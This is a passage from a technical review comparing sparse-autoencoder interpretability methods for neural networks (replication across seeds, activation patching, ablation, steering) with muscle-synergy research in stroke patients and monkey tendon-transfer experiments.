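For the third prediction, that lost parents return, Peng and colleagues used hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, SAEs detected every level best at one of the two largest sizes. The letter A shows how a parent can disappear in between. For each SAE, they chose the latent that best detected words starting with A and measured how many words with particular beginnings activated it:

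| Latents in the SAE | Limit on active latents | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" covered most of the words beginning with "a", and the latent for the letter itself had disappeared. The largest SAE had both the specific latents and the letter latent. But it also allowed more latents to be active at once, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit, the letter latent no longer disappeared. They accept that too strict a limit may be the main cause of splitting. The letter latent's return is therefore weak evidence about the effect of SAE size, although it does show that splitting need not continue indefinitely.

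None of these tests involved a network that writes text or takes actions. Embedding models are trained to place similar texts close together, which might make their topics unusually easy to separate. Peng and colleagues propose testing the intermediate activations of language models next.

### More data and better encoders

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. In Gemma-2-2B, the loss recovered was already close to the reference level at 5 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2 per cent of its latents with the reference SAE, rising to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well long before their latents agree.

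A looser measure gave much higher figures. For 67 per cent of the latents at 5 million tokens, the encoder and the decoder matched the same partner, however low the similarity. Shared starting values may account for part of this. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same number in their SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. One of these pairs has an average similarity below 0.2, so the match may be left over from the starting values.

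Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on less data will learn the same latents as the full-data SAE if there are enough activations, the training objective has only one best set of latents, and training finds that set. If several sets are equally good, SAEs can learn different ones however much data they are trained on.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the SAE in three ways. They allowed negative strengths, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. They added a penalty that keeps directions likely to be active together close to perpendicular. They also let the encoder compute the strengths in five steps instead of one. Their tests measured both how similar the matched directions were and how much the sets of active latents overlapped on the same input.

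Both measurements are necessary because two SAEs can have identical directions and still describe an input differently. Suppose a dictionary contains four directions of length 1 for which

$$(1,0,0)+(0,1,0) = \left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)+\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) = (1,1,0).$$

One SAE could activate the first two latents and another the last two, with equal sparsity and no reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues' assumption about cancelling combinations excludes such dictionaries, and Nelson and colleagues' penalty discourages them.

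On synthetic data, the three changes together raised the average similarity of directions between seeds from 0.61 to 0.999 and the overlap of active latents from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.81 for similarity and 0.40 for overlap. With 40 active latents in each SAE, an overlap of 0.40 means the two share about 23. Negative strengths alone raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.63. All three changes together gave 0.80 and 0.38, slightly worse than the ordinary SAE, even though they produced the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining difficulty lies in the training process.

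In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) dropped the encoder. For each activation, their method searches for the latent strengths that best balance reconstruction and sparsity, then adjusts them to undo the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes. A second penalty discourages near-copies among latents that are active together. They tested the method on two vision models and two small language models, with three seeds for each setting. The latents' directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 per cent higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 2 and 13 per cent higher than the best type on each measure.

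Their synthetic data also provide a check on whether replication is a useful test. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the truth at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. This is good evidence that poor agreement is a warning sign. High agreement is less conclusive for a real network, because its activations may not be sparse sums of directions.

Agreement between seeds can rise when a dictionary gets worse. Without the penalty on near-copies, the method's similarity between seeds on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. Repeatable methods can also differ in how finely they divide a concept. In a larger dictionary, Choi and colleagues found six latents for golden retrievers instead of one, covering features such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept a single, almost unchanged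 retriever latent as they grew. Neither result shows which level of detail CLIP uses.

### Synergies in both arms after a stroke

Motor neuroscientists can compare two limbs of one person, although they can't rerun a nervous system from another seed. In *Stability of muscle synergies for voluntary actions after cortical stroke in humans*, Cheung, Piron and colleagues (2009) compared the two arms of stroke patients. They found similar synergies in both arms, even though the size and location of the damage varied between patients.

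A grouping that depended on the damaged cortex should have changed, so the result rules out that explanation. The limb could still be the cause, as it could when synergies return in another posture. Surgery that changes how a muscle pulls would better separate the effects of the nervous system from those of the limb.

People's limbs differ only slightly, and the synergy hypothesis makes no firm prediction about whether their synergies should match. Bizzi and Cheung expect these small differences to change some synergies. Similar synergies would then support a common neural organisation, while different ones would reflect adaptation to each body. To make the comparison informative, researchers would have to predict from a person's anatomy which synergies should differ and by how much.

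*Evidence of synergy coordination patterns of upper-limb motor control in stroke patients* notes that other studies of stroke have found changes in the number and structure of synergies. The merging and splitting that Bizzi and Cheung describe resemble what happens to latents when an SAE changes size, and require the same caution. If researchers extract six synergies from one arm and four from the other, some of the six may look merged only because the second analysis allows fewer synergies. Repeating the comparison with the same number of synergies for each arm would show how much of the merging remains.

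### Errors that repeat and features that go missing

Rerunning PCA on Ting and Chvatal's two simulated muscles returns exactly the same wrong components, because PCA has no random starting values. An SAE's training objective can also make the same errors recur. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so a "starts with S" latent that misses "short" could return in SAEs trained from different seeds. A method with different assumptions is a better check for such errors than more seeds.

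A real feature can also fail to return. Every feature in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data was real by construction, yet SAEs missed most of the rare ones. If an SAE finds a feature in one run out of ten, a second run has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. This matters for an agent whose most important behaviour is rare, such as an emergency stop. Before rejecting a latent that appears in only one SAE, researchers could train larger SAEs, or use recordings in which the agent stops much more often, and then look for the latent again in the agent's normal activity.

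## Perturbing the body and the nervous system

Muscle synergies can recur in every posture and in both arms because the limb's mechanics recur too, so recurrence alone doesn't settle the question. A perturbation test reduces this ambiguity by changing part of the system and checking a prediction that should hold only if the synergies are real. Motor neuroscientists have stimulated neurons with electrodes, changed how each muscle moves a cursor on a screen, and cut tendons and reattached them elsewhere.

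### Stimulating the spinal cord and cortex

Early tests used frogs with the spinal cord disconnected from the brain. Researchers stimulated one spot in the cord and measured the force at the end of the leg in many positions, which gave a map called a force field. Bizzi and Cheung report that stimulating two spots at once produced the sum of their separate force fields in 83 per cent of cases. Adding force fields this way would make it easy to build movements from a few parts, but the result is weak evidence that the parts are groups of muscles. Stimulating two spots would also produce the sum if each spot activated only one muscle and the muscles' forces added up.

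Muscle recordings are more direct evidence. In 2001, Saltiel and colleagues used a chemical to excite neurons at sites in the frog's spinal cord. Unlike an electric current, the chemical mostly does not activate nerve fibres that only pass through the site. *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* (Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues, 2014) reports that the resulting muscle patterns had few dimensions and varied systematically with location in the cord.

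In 2010, Corey Hart and Simon Giszter found neurons in the frog's spinal cord whose activity correlated better with the strengths of synergies than with the activity of individual muscles. Neurons that drive a whole group of muscles would show this pattern, but averaging can also contribute to it. Suppose a neuron carries a signal that two muscles share, and each muscle adds independent noise with the same variance as the signal. The neuron's correlation is 0.71 with either muscle and 0.82 with their average. A synergy's strength is a similar average, so a neuron can correlate better with it than with any single muscle, whatever the source of the shared signal.

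In 2012, Overduin and colleagues reported the effects of stimulating the brain rather than the spinal cord. They stimulated the motor cortex of two monkeys for 150 to 500 milliseconds at a time. The hand moved towards a particular posture, and the muscle activity decomposed into a few synergies. In one monkey, all six of these synergies matched ones among the eight found in natural grasping. The stimulation took place outside the grasping task, so the demands of that task can't easily explain the match.

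The 2014 study added recordings of 94 neurons at the stimulated sites while the monkeys reached for, grasped and carried 25 objects. More often than expected by chance, the synergy that stimulation evoked most strongly at a site was also the one that nearby neurons followed most closely. But the match could beat chance even if the cortex did not control muscles in fixed groups. If the neurons at one site drove a single wrist muscle, stimulation there would activate that muscle, and the neurons would also follow it during grasping. Both measurements would then favor whichever synergy gives that muscle the most weight.

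Overduin and colleagues accept that the cortex may select synergies without storing them, which would fit the stroke studies.

### Muscle activity that stimulation misses

An electrode activates neurons near its tip all at once, and researchers can test only a limited number of sites, so stimulation may reveal only part of what the nervous system can do. Zaaimi, Dean and Baker (2017), in *Different contributions of primary motor cortex, reticular formation, and spinal cord*, measured how much it reveals in five monkeys. They stimulated the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem, with single pulses just strong enough to affect a muscle. They also used a data logger to record the monkeys' natural muscle activity as the animals moved freely in their home cage.

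Combinations of the evoked patterns could not reproduce 50 per cent of the natural activity for the motor cortex, 52 per cent for the spinal cord and 56 per cent for the reticular formation. Patterns evoked from the reticular formation approximated natural activity with less total activation, but less exactly. Zaaimi and colleagues suggest that the reticular formation supplies coarse muscle groups, which the cortex and spinal cord then refine.

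The missing half means that the evoked synergies are not a complete list of what the nervous system can control. An animal could use those muscle groups for some purposes and control muscles individually for others. But the missing half does not refute synergies, because stronger pulses or more sites might have evoked other patterns. The pulses in the cortex affected an average of only 1.5 muscles per site.

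Zaaimi and colleagues also point out that the long stimulation in the 2012 study may have spread to distant parts of the nervous system, which would make it unclear where the synergies came from. *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns* (Capaday, 2022) reports that, in anaesthetised cats, 50 milliseconds of stimulation activated the same muscles as 500 milliseconds. The long duration therefore probably did not create the synergies, although even 50 milliseconds of repeated pulses can spread further than a single weak pulse.

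### Virtual surgery

Stimulation that activates several muscles together doesn't show whether the animal uses those groups, called synergies, to control its movements. d'Avella and Pai (2010) proposed a test in *Modularity for Sensorimotor Control*. They predicted that a controller built from synergies would adapt faster to a change it could handle by recombining them than to one that required new synergies. A controller that commands each muscle individually should not show this difference.

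Denise Berger, d'Avella and colleagues ran the test in 2013. Eight people pushed with one hand against a fixed device and steered a cursor with their arm muscles, as in Berger and d'Avella's force-control study. The researchers used NMF to find each person's synergies. Changing the map from muscle activity to cursor forces let them simulate surgery that rearranged the tendons.

A simplified arm with four muscles shows the difference between the two kinds of virtual surgery. Suppose the targets lie between right and up, synergy A activates muscles 1 and 2 equally, and synergy B activates muscles 3 and 4 equally.

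| | Muscle 1 | Muscle 2 | Muscle 3 | Muscle 4 | Synergy A | Synergy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | right | right | up | up | right | up |
| Compatible surgery | up | up | right | right | up | right |
| Incompatible surgery | right | up | right | up | diagonal | diagonal |

After the compatible surgery, the person can still reach every target by swapping the roles of A and B. After the incompatible surgery, both synergies push along the same diagonal, so no combination of them pushes straight right. Muscles 1 and 3 together would push that way, but neither synergy activates that pair.

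For a controller of individual muscles, the incompatible surgery looks no harder. It changes the direction of only two muscles, whereas the compatible surgery changes all four. The difference between the controllers also follows from how quickly they can reduce their errors. Let $H$ contain the forces of the muscles, $W$ the synergies and $e$ the force error. If a controller knows the new map and corrects each muscle in proportion to its effect on the error, one correction gives

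$$e_{\mathrm{new}} = e - \eta\,HH^{\mathsf T}e,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In this example, $HH^{\mathsf T}$ is twice the identity matrix after either surgery, so every error shrinks at the same speed. A controller that can adjust only the strengths of synergies has $(HW)(HW)^{\mathsf T}$ in its place. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 4 and 4 after the compatible surgery, but 4 and 0 after the incompatible one. The zero means that one kind of error, too much upward force and too little to the right, never shrinks.

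The experimenters also had to make the surgeries comparable in difficulty, because any harder task takes longer to learn. They chose pairs that people could overcome with similar changes to the activity of individual muscles. *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction in which both surgeries rotate the same pattern of muscle activity. The compatible surgery rotates it towards another pattern that the synergies can produce, while the incompatible surgery rotates it towards one that they can't produce and that previously had no effect on the force.

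People adapted much more slowly to the incompatible surgeries. Their original synergies also described their muscle activity less well as practice went on, which suggests that people were developing new patterns. In *Synergies and Modularity in Human Sensorimotor Control* (2013), the UBC Sensorimotor Systems Lab, which took part in the study, called the results "direct evidence" that synergies are key elements of motor control.

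This evidence is stronger than a good fit to recordings because the experiment tested a prediction made in advance. The biomechanical objection is also weaker here because the hand stayed still and a computer moved the cursor, so the mechanics of the arm did not determine which muscle combinations would reach a target. But a person who had used a real arm for decades could have learned habits that match its mechanics, and the experiment can't distinguish learned groups from inborn ones.

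Later work suggests that the groups can change. *Task space exploration improves adaptation after incompatible virtual surgeries* (Berger, Borzelli and d'Avella, 2022) found that people could learn to control the cursor after an incompatible surgery if they had enough time to explore. *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke* (Berger and d'Avella, 2024) concludes that synergies "are not hard-wired". It also reports that some changes in muscle activity persisted after the map returned to normal, and even during a later compatible surgery.

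### Whether slow learning requires synergies

Dal'Bello and colleagues built a model that learns from its errors in the same task. One part of it chooses the strengths $c$ of five synergies for each target, another part contains the synergies $W$, and a third contains the controller's own estimate $\hat H$ of how muscles affect the cursor. After each attempt, the synergies change by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\hat H^{\mathsf T}e\,c^{\mathsf T},$$

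apart from a term that discourages effort. The strengths change in a similar way, and $\hat H$ changes whenever it predicts the wrong force. The model therefore has to discover what the surgery did before it can correct its errors reliably.

The model reproduced the main human results, including slower learning and a larger decline in how well the original synergies fit after incompatible surgeries. When Dal'Bello and colleagues kept the synergies fixed, the error after an incompatible surgery did not fall. People eventually improve, so this is evidence against a controller with permanently fixed synergies.

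The fit declined less in the model than in people. The model also learned a compatible surgery about as fast as a simple rotation of the cursor's movement, whereas people found compatible surgeries harder than changes applied directly to the force. Dal'Bello and colleagues suggest that the synergies used to design a real experiment are only estimates, so a "compatible" surgery may also disturb muscle activity that the estimates miss. In another simulation, the fit fell after the compatible surgery even though the synergies were fixed, because stronger muscle activity brought more noise. A drop in fit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that new synergies have formed.

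In the most important simulation for the synergy hypothesis, the controller had the correct map immediately. The controller then adapted to the incompatible surgery as fast as to the compatible one, even though its synergies had to change. In this model, much of the delay came from discovering the new map rather than replacing the synergies.

A controller of individual muscles could be slow for the same reason. If such a controller corrects its errors with the old map $\hat H$ in the four-muscle example, the matrix that governs its learning is $H\hat H^{\mathsf T}$, which has eigenvalues of 2 and 0 after the incompatible surgery. The controller raises muscles 1 and 2 together because both used to push right, so until it learns the new map, it can't fix the errors that the synergy controller can't fix. The old map would also give wrong corrections after the complete exchange in the compatible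 example, but it would still reduce every error if a compatible surgery turned all forces by less than 90 degrees.

Simulations of controllers with access to the new map support the original prediction. In 2023 work described by Dal'Bello and colleagues, Victor Barradas and colleagues found that a controller with fixed synergies learned incompatible surgeries more slowly than compatible ones, while a controller without synergies could learn them slightly faster. *Theoretical limits on the speed of learning inverse models* (Barradas, Koike and Schweighofer, 2022) explains such differences by how evenly errors shrink in different directions, as the eigenvalues do in the example. Matching surgeries on the size of the required changes therefore doesn't ensure that they are equally difficult to learn.

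In *Modeling neural adaptation to tendon transfer*, Kawakita and Gallego used agents that controlled a simulated hand and had to learn, through reinforcement learning, the effects of surgery on one to four fingers. The agents took longer to overcome incompatible transfers, even without added constraints. If this result holds, slower learning is not unique to controllers with built-in synergies. But the incompatible transfers also caused larger initial drops in performance, so they may simply have been harder. A better comparison would match the initial drop and use agents that control muscles individually and have to learn the new map.

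### The same test on neurons

In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues applied the logic of virtual surgery to the brain, using a brain-computer interface that recorded neurons in monkeys' motor cortex and turned their activity into cursor movements. The activity mostly stayed within a neural manifold, a space with far fewer dimensions than there were neurons. The task may have been too simple to produce activity in more dimensions, as Gao and colleagues argued about such recordings, but *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that connections between the neurons could also restrict their activity.

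Sadtler and colleagues changed how monkeys' neural activity moved a cursor. After a within-manifold perturbation, the monkeys could control the cursor by using their usual activity patterns for new directions, as in a compatible surgery. After an outside-manifold perturbation, they needed patterns their neurons did not normally produce. The monkeys readily learned within-manifold perturbations but had much more difficulty with outside-manifold ones.

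If the original task were the only reason for the manifold, the neurons should have been able to leave it when a new map made doing so rewarding. The interface also removes the limb from control of the cursor. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that the recorded neurons provide all of the input and the decoding algorithm completely defines their effect on the cursor.

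In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys could overcome this restriction and produce new patterns after several days of training, much as people can adapt to incompatible surgeries with enough practice. The order of activity may be harder to change. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby, Degenhart and Grigsby challenged monkeys to change their natural sequences of neural activity, including by reversing them, but the monkeys could not.

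Artificial networks should be interpreted as cautiously as Kawakita and Gallego's agents. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, outside-manifold perturbations produced larger errors even when the simulated network's activity was unconstrained.

Virtual surgery and Sadtler's experiment also cannot identify the individual components, because they test only the whole set of patterns the components can produce. For example, the two pairs of synergies that fitted the same three-muscle recording perfectly span the same plane. Slow learning outside that plane would be evidence that the plane matters to the controller, but not that either pair is the right one.

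### Swapping a monkey's tendons

In two monkeys, Philipp and colleagues cut the tendons of a muscle that bends the fingers and a muscle that straightens them, then attached each muscle to the other's tendon. By stimulating the muscles electrically and filming the fingers, they confirmed that the former flexor now straightened the fingers and the former extensor bent them. Ultrasound and further stimulation over the following months gave no sign that the tendons had torn or become slack.

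The operation altered the limb but left the brain and spinal cord intact. If synergies reflect only the limb and the task, the transferred muscles should change groups. The former extensor should join the muscles that bend the fingers, because it now helps bend them. If stretch reflexes explain the synergies, a similar change should occur, because the muscle now stretches when the fingers straighten instead of when they bend.

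To see how large the change could be, suppose an extensor synergy contains three equally weighted muscles and the transferred flexor replaces one of them. With the four muscles in a fixed order, the weights change from $(1,1,1,0)$ to $(0,1,1,1)$. The cosine similarity between these patterns is two thirds, so their cosine distance (one minus the similarity) is 0.33.

Philipp and colleagues found much smaller changes. They used NMF to extract four synergies from each day's recordings and compared them with the average synergies from before surgery. For the main flexor and extensor synergies, the average distance was 0.03 in Monkey A and 0.09 in Monkey B, while distances between different synergies were above 0.60. The muscles stayed in the same groups although two of them now had opposite effects.

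The timing of the synergies changed instead. When recordings resumed three to four weeks after surgery, Monkey A activated its extensor synergy while closing its hand and its flexor synergy while opening it. Monkey B's extensor synergy shifted similarly. The new timing suited the transferred muscles but not the others. The extensor synergy still included muscles with their original tendons, which straightened the fingers or wrist while the transferred muscle bent the fingers.

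The monkeys initially took longer to form a grip. The time rose from about 0.2 to 0.66 seconds in Monkey A and from 0.17 to 0.32 seconds in Monkey B, and returned to normal after roughly 40 and 48 days, respectively. Around day 66 in Monkey A and day 48 in Monkey B, the timing of the affected synergies switched back towards its original pattern within a few days. By the end, the shape of the timing pattern had a similarity of over 0.90 to the original, although the difference was still statistically significant.

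Once the old timing returned, the transferred extensor was again active when the hand opened, even though it now bent the fingers. The monkeys seem to have compensated by bending the wrist, which tightens the tendons that run over the back of the hand and pulls the fingers open. In Monkey B, wrist angle explained none of the variation in finger angle before surgery, but 58 per cent around day 56. The video of Monkey A was not sharp enough for this analysis, but the monkey's wrist flexors became active earlier, just before it grasped the object.

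This is the strongest evidence so far that the nervous system contributes to muscle groups. A controller free to choose the best activation for each muscle would have benefited from separating the transferred muscles from their old partners. The monkeys instead kept them together for months and learned a different movement. Philipp and colleagues conclude that the stable synergies are building blocks of neural control.

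The study has only two animals, and they performed different tasks. Monkey A pulled a rod with a precise grip, while Monkey B, which would not use that grip consistently, picked up food. Their secondary synergies, which involve the wrist, also changed in different ways. In Monkey B, the signals from the transferred flexor and two wrist flexors deteriorated after surgery. Philipp and colleagues left these three muscles out of all of Monkey B's synergy analyses, including those from before surgery. This makes the before-and-after comparison fair, but it covers only one of the two transferred muscles. The journal's editors also criticized an earlier version of the study because neither monkey had a full set of muscle and movement measurements.

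The use of NMF could also have hidden changes in how the monkeys controlled individual muscles. Philipp and colleagues chose four synergies because four passed the cut-off of 80 per cent of the variance explained, and any such changes could be in the part left unexplained. The cosine distance also gives little weight to a muscle that contributes little to a synergy, so such a muscle could change groups without affecting the result much.

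The individual muscle recordings are a partial check because they don't depend on NMF. In both monkeys, several extensors that the surgeons had not moved changed their timing and then reverted along with the transferred extensor. But two wrist flexors in Monkey A changed in other ways, and one wrist extensor in Monkey B stayed fairly stable. Electrodes can also pick up some signal from neighbouring muscles, which would make the muscles look more closely linked than they are. Placing each pair of electrodes close together reduces this problem.

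The muscles could also keep activating together because the nervous system's map of them is outdated. If it still treated the transferred muscle as an extensor, it would correct that muscle along with the other extensors, even if they didn't form a fixed group. This explanation becomes less plausible as the weeks pass, because the monkeys receive feedback every time they move their fingers. To test it, researchers could train the monkeys to activate the transferred muscle without its old partners and see whether they learn this faster than separating other muscles.

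Researchers would also need a better estimate of which muscle groupings suit the altered limb. The prediction that the transferred muscles should change groups assumes that the monkeys would keep opening their hands in the old way, but the monkeys learned to use the wrist. Philipp and colleagues propose building a mechanical model of each monkey's arm, which researchers could use to repeat De Groote and colleagues' least-effort test on the movements the monkeys actually made.

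## Intervening on trained networks

Researchers can change a few numbers in a trained network, run the same input again and compare the outputs within seconds, whereas after swapping a monkey's tendons they had to wait months to see how its muscle activity settled. These network experiments are the main evidence for the fifth of Shi and colleagues' levels, that changing a feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. Most disputes about interventions concern the pathway, which is harder to observe than the change in behaviour.

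### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component. To remove a latent with unit direction $v$ and strength $f$ on some input, researchers replace the activations $h$ with $h - fv$ and run the later layers as usual. Some set the strength to its average instead of zero, because zero may be unusual for that input. If the output gets worse, the network depended on the component for that input.

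Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store part of the model's activity from this run and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark or its city. To patch along a single direction $v$, they shift the second run's activations until their projection on $v$ matches the first run's:

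$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Success supports the claim that this direction carries the information that differs between the two inputs.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, and doesn't need a second input. If adding a "French" direction makes a model answer in French, this shows that later layers can respond to that direction. The model's output language may still depend on something else when nobody is steering it.

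### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Their smallest example has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through the third unit. The first unit follows the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit has a strong connection to the output but is called dormant because it is always zero.

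Now patch from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two projections differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units:

$$(1,0,1) \to (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The network behaves exactly as if its input had changed to 5, although the third unit still has the value 1. Patching the first or second unit alone would change nothing, because of these two, only the first differs between the runs and only the second influences the output.

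Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads, which move information between words, signal in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feedforward part of layer 8 lies between the two sets of heads, but Wang's group found no significant role for it.

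Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in this feedforward layer and in the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They then removed the part of each direction that lies in the nullspace, the set of directions a weight matrix turns into zero. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. This preference is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores from which the model calculates probabilities. Removing 100 per cent of it makes the names equally likely.

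| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the feedforward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the feedforward layer removed almost half of the preference, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The layer's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input, called the nullspace, affect nothing downstream. Most of the feedforward direction's effect depended on its component in this nullspace, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its own nullspace component.

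In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that researchers could change a fact a network had learned by editing a layer that did not seem to store it. According to Makelov and colleagues, this may be because such an edit can work by creating a dormant pathway.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information. They apply the nullspace test to the third unit in the small example, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the true pathway. Removing the nullspace part of $(0,0,1)$ leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Patching with this vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains and the test rejects the correct direction.

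This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is only about 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger. The test still can't separate the two candidates in this network, because the dormant-pathway direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends on only one direction, $(0,2,1)$, and removing the nullspace part of either candidate leaves a multiple of it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions remain.

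Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the small example. Rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the distinction depends partly on how the layer is described. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the feedforward layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 per cent rate of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a model can lose half its logit difference when its probability for the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, which hardly matters. But GPT-2 typically started with much higher odds for the right name, about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of its logit difference would reduce those odds to about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer stays the same.

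Their criticism of the fact-editing experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction could simply produce the other fact's answer. A direction that represents a city should also work for landmarks that weren't used to find it.

Both groups find that the name's position is much easier to change in the residual stream than in the feedforward layer, so they disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. DAS selects a direction because patching it works, so successful patching is weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

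### Ablations that change nothing

Ablation can miss components that a network uses. Suppose an agent has two latents, $a$ and $b$, that both have strength 1 near an obstacle, and it brakes when $a+b$ exceeds 0.5. Deleting either latent leaves a total of 1, so the agent fails to brake only if both are deleted. A researcher who tests latents one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

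A second pathway may also become active only after the first is ablated. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found such backup behaviour in language models in 2023. When this happens, ablation changes the computation it was supposed to measure.

Patching one component at a time can also miss a signal that several components carry together. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in layer 8 of GPT-2. Patching single attention heads flipped none of the answers, patching the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20 per cent, and patching a direction in the combined attention output flipped about 48 per cent.

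Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong, because it recalls facts through several paths. The neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the information is spread out but still readable. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1 per cent of the time.

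Deleting components in groups helps reveal redundancy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. An SAE with 2,048 latents already has about 2.1 million pairs, and some behaviours may have three or more sufficient pathways, in which case deleting pairs would not be enough.

### Activations the network never produces

Interventions can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1. Both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are natural, but patching the second value of $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that exhaustively patching single units eventually produces a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box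 aligned with the units' axes.

They also measured three methods on real models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. The methods' conclusions can still be right, because the shift doesn't affect the output if the later layers ignore its direction.

In other cases, the departure itself causes the result. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three ReLU units is above zero. They then steered two class B inputs by adding the class A average minus the class B average.

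| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both B inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the output would attribute both results to the class A mechanism.

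Grant and colleagues then moved the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The network no longer classified the input as A, which they take as confirming that the departure had caused the change. The check is less conclusive than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the exact average of the two A inputs, which the network doesn't classify as A either.

A hidden unit may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal slightly above 0.75 sends the first steered input to a third class, though a signal of 1 would not send any natural input there. An intervention that looks safe in one set of tests can therefore change behaviour in other contexts.

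Grant and colleagues reduced these departures by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to the average of natural activations that have the intended values. On a Llama-based language model, a small penalty reduced the departure without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, directions that caused smaller departures also transferred better to classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure lowers but does not remove the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

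### Maps that fit random networks

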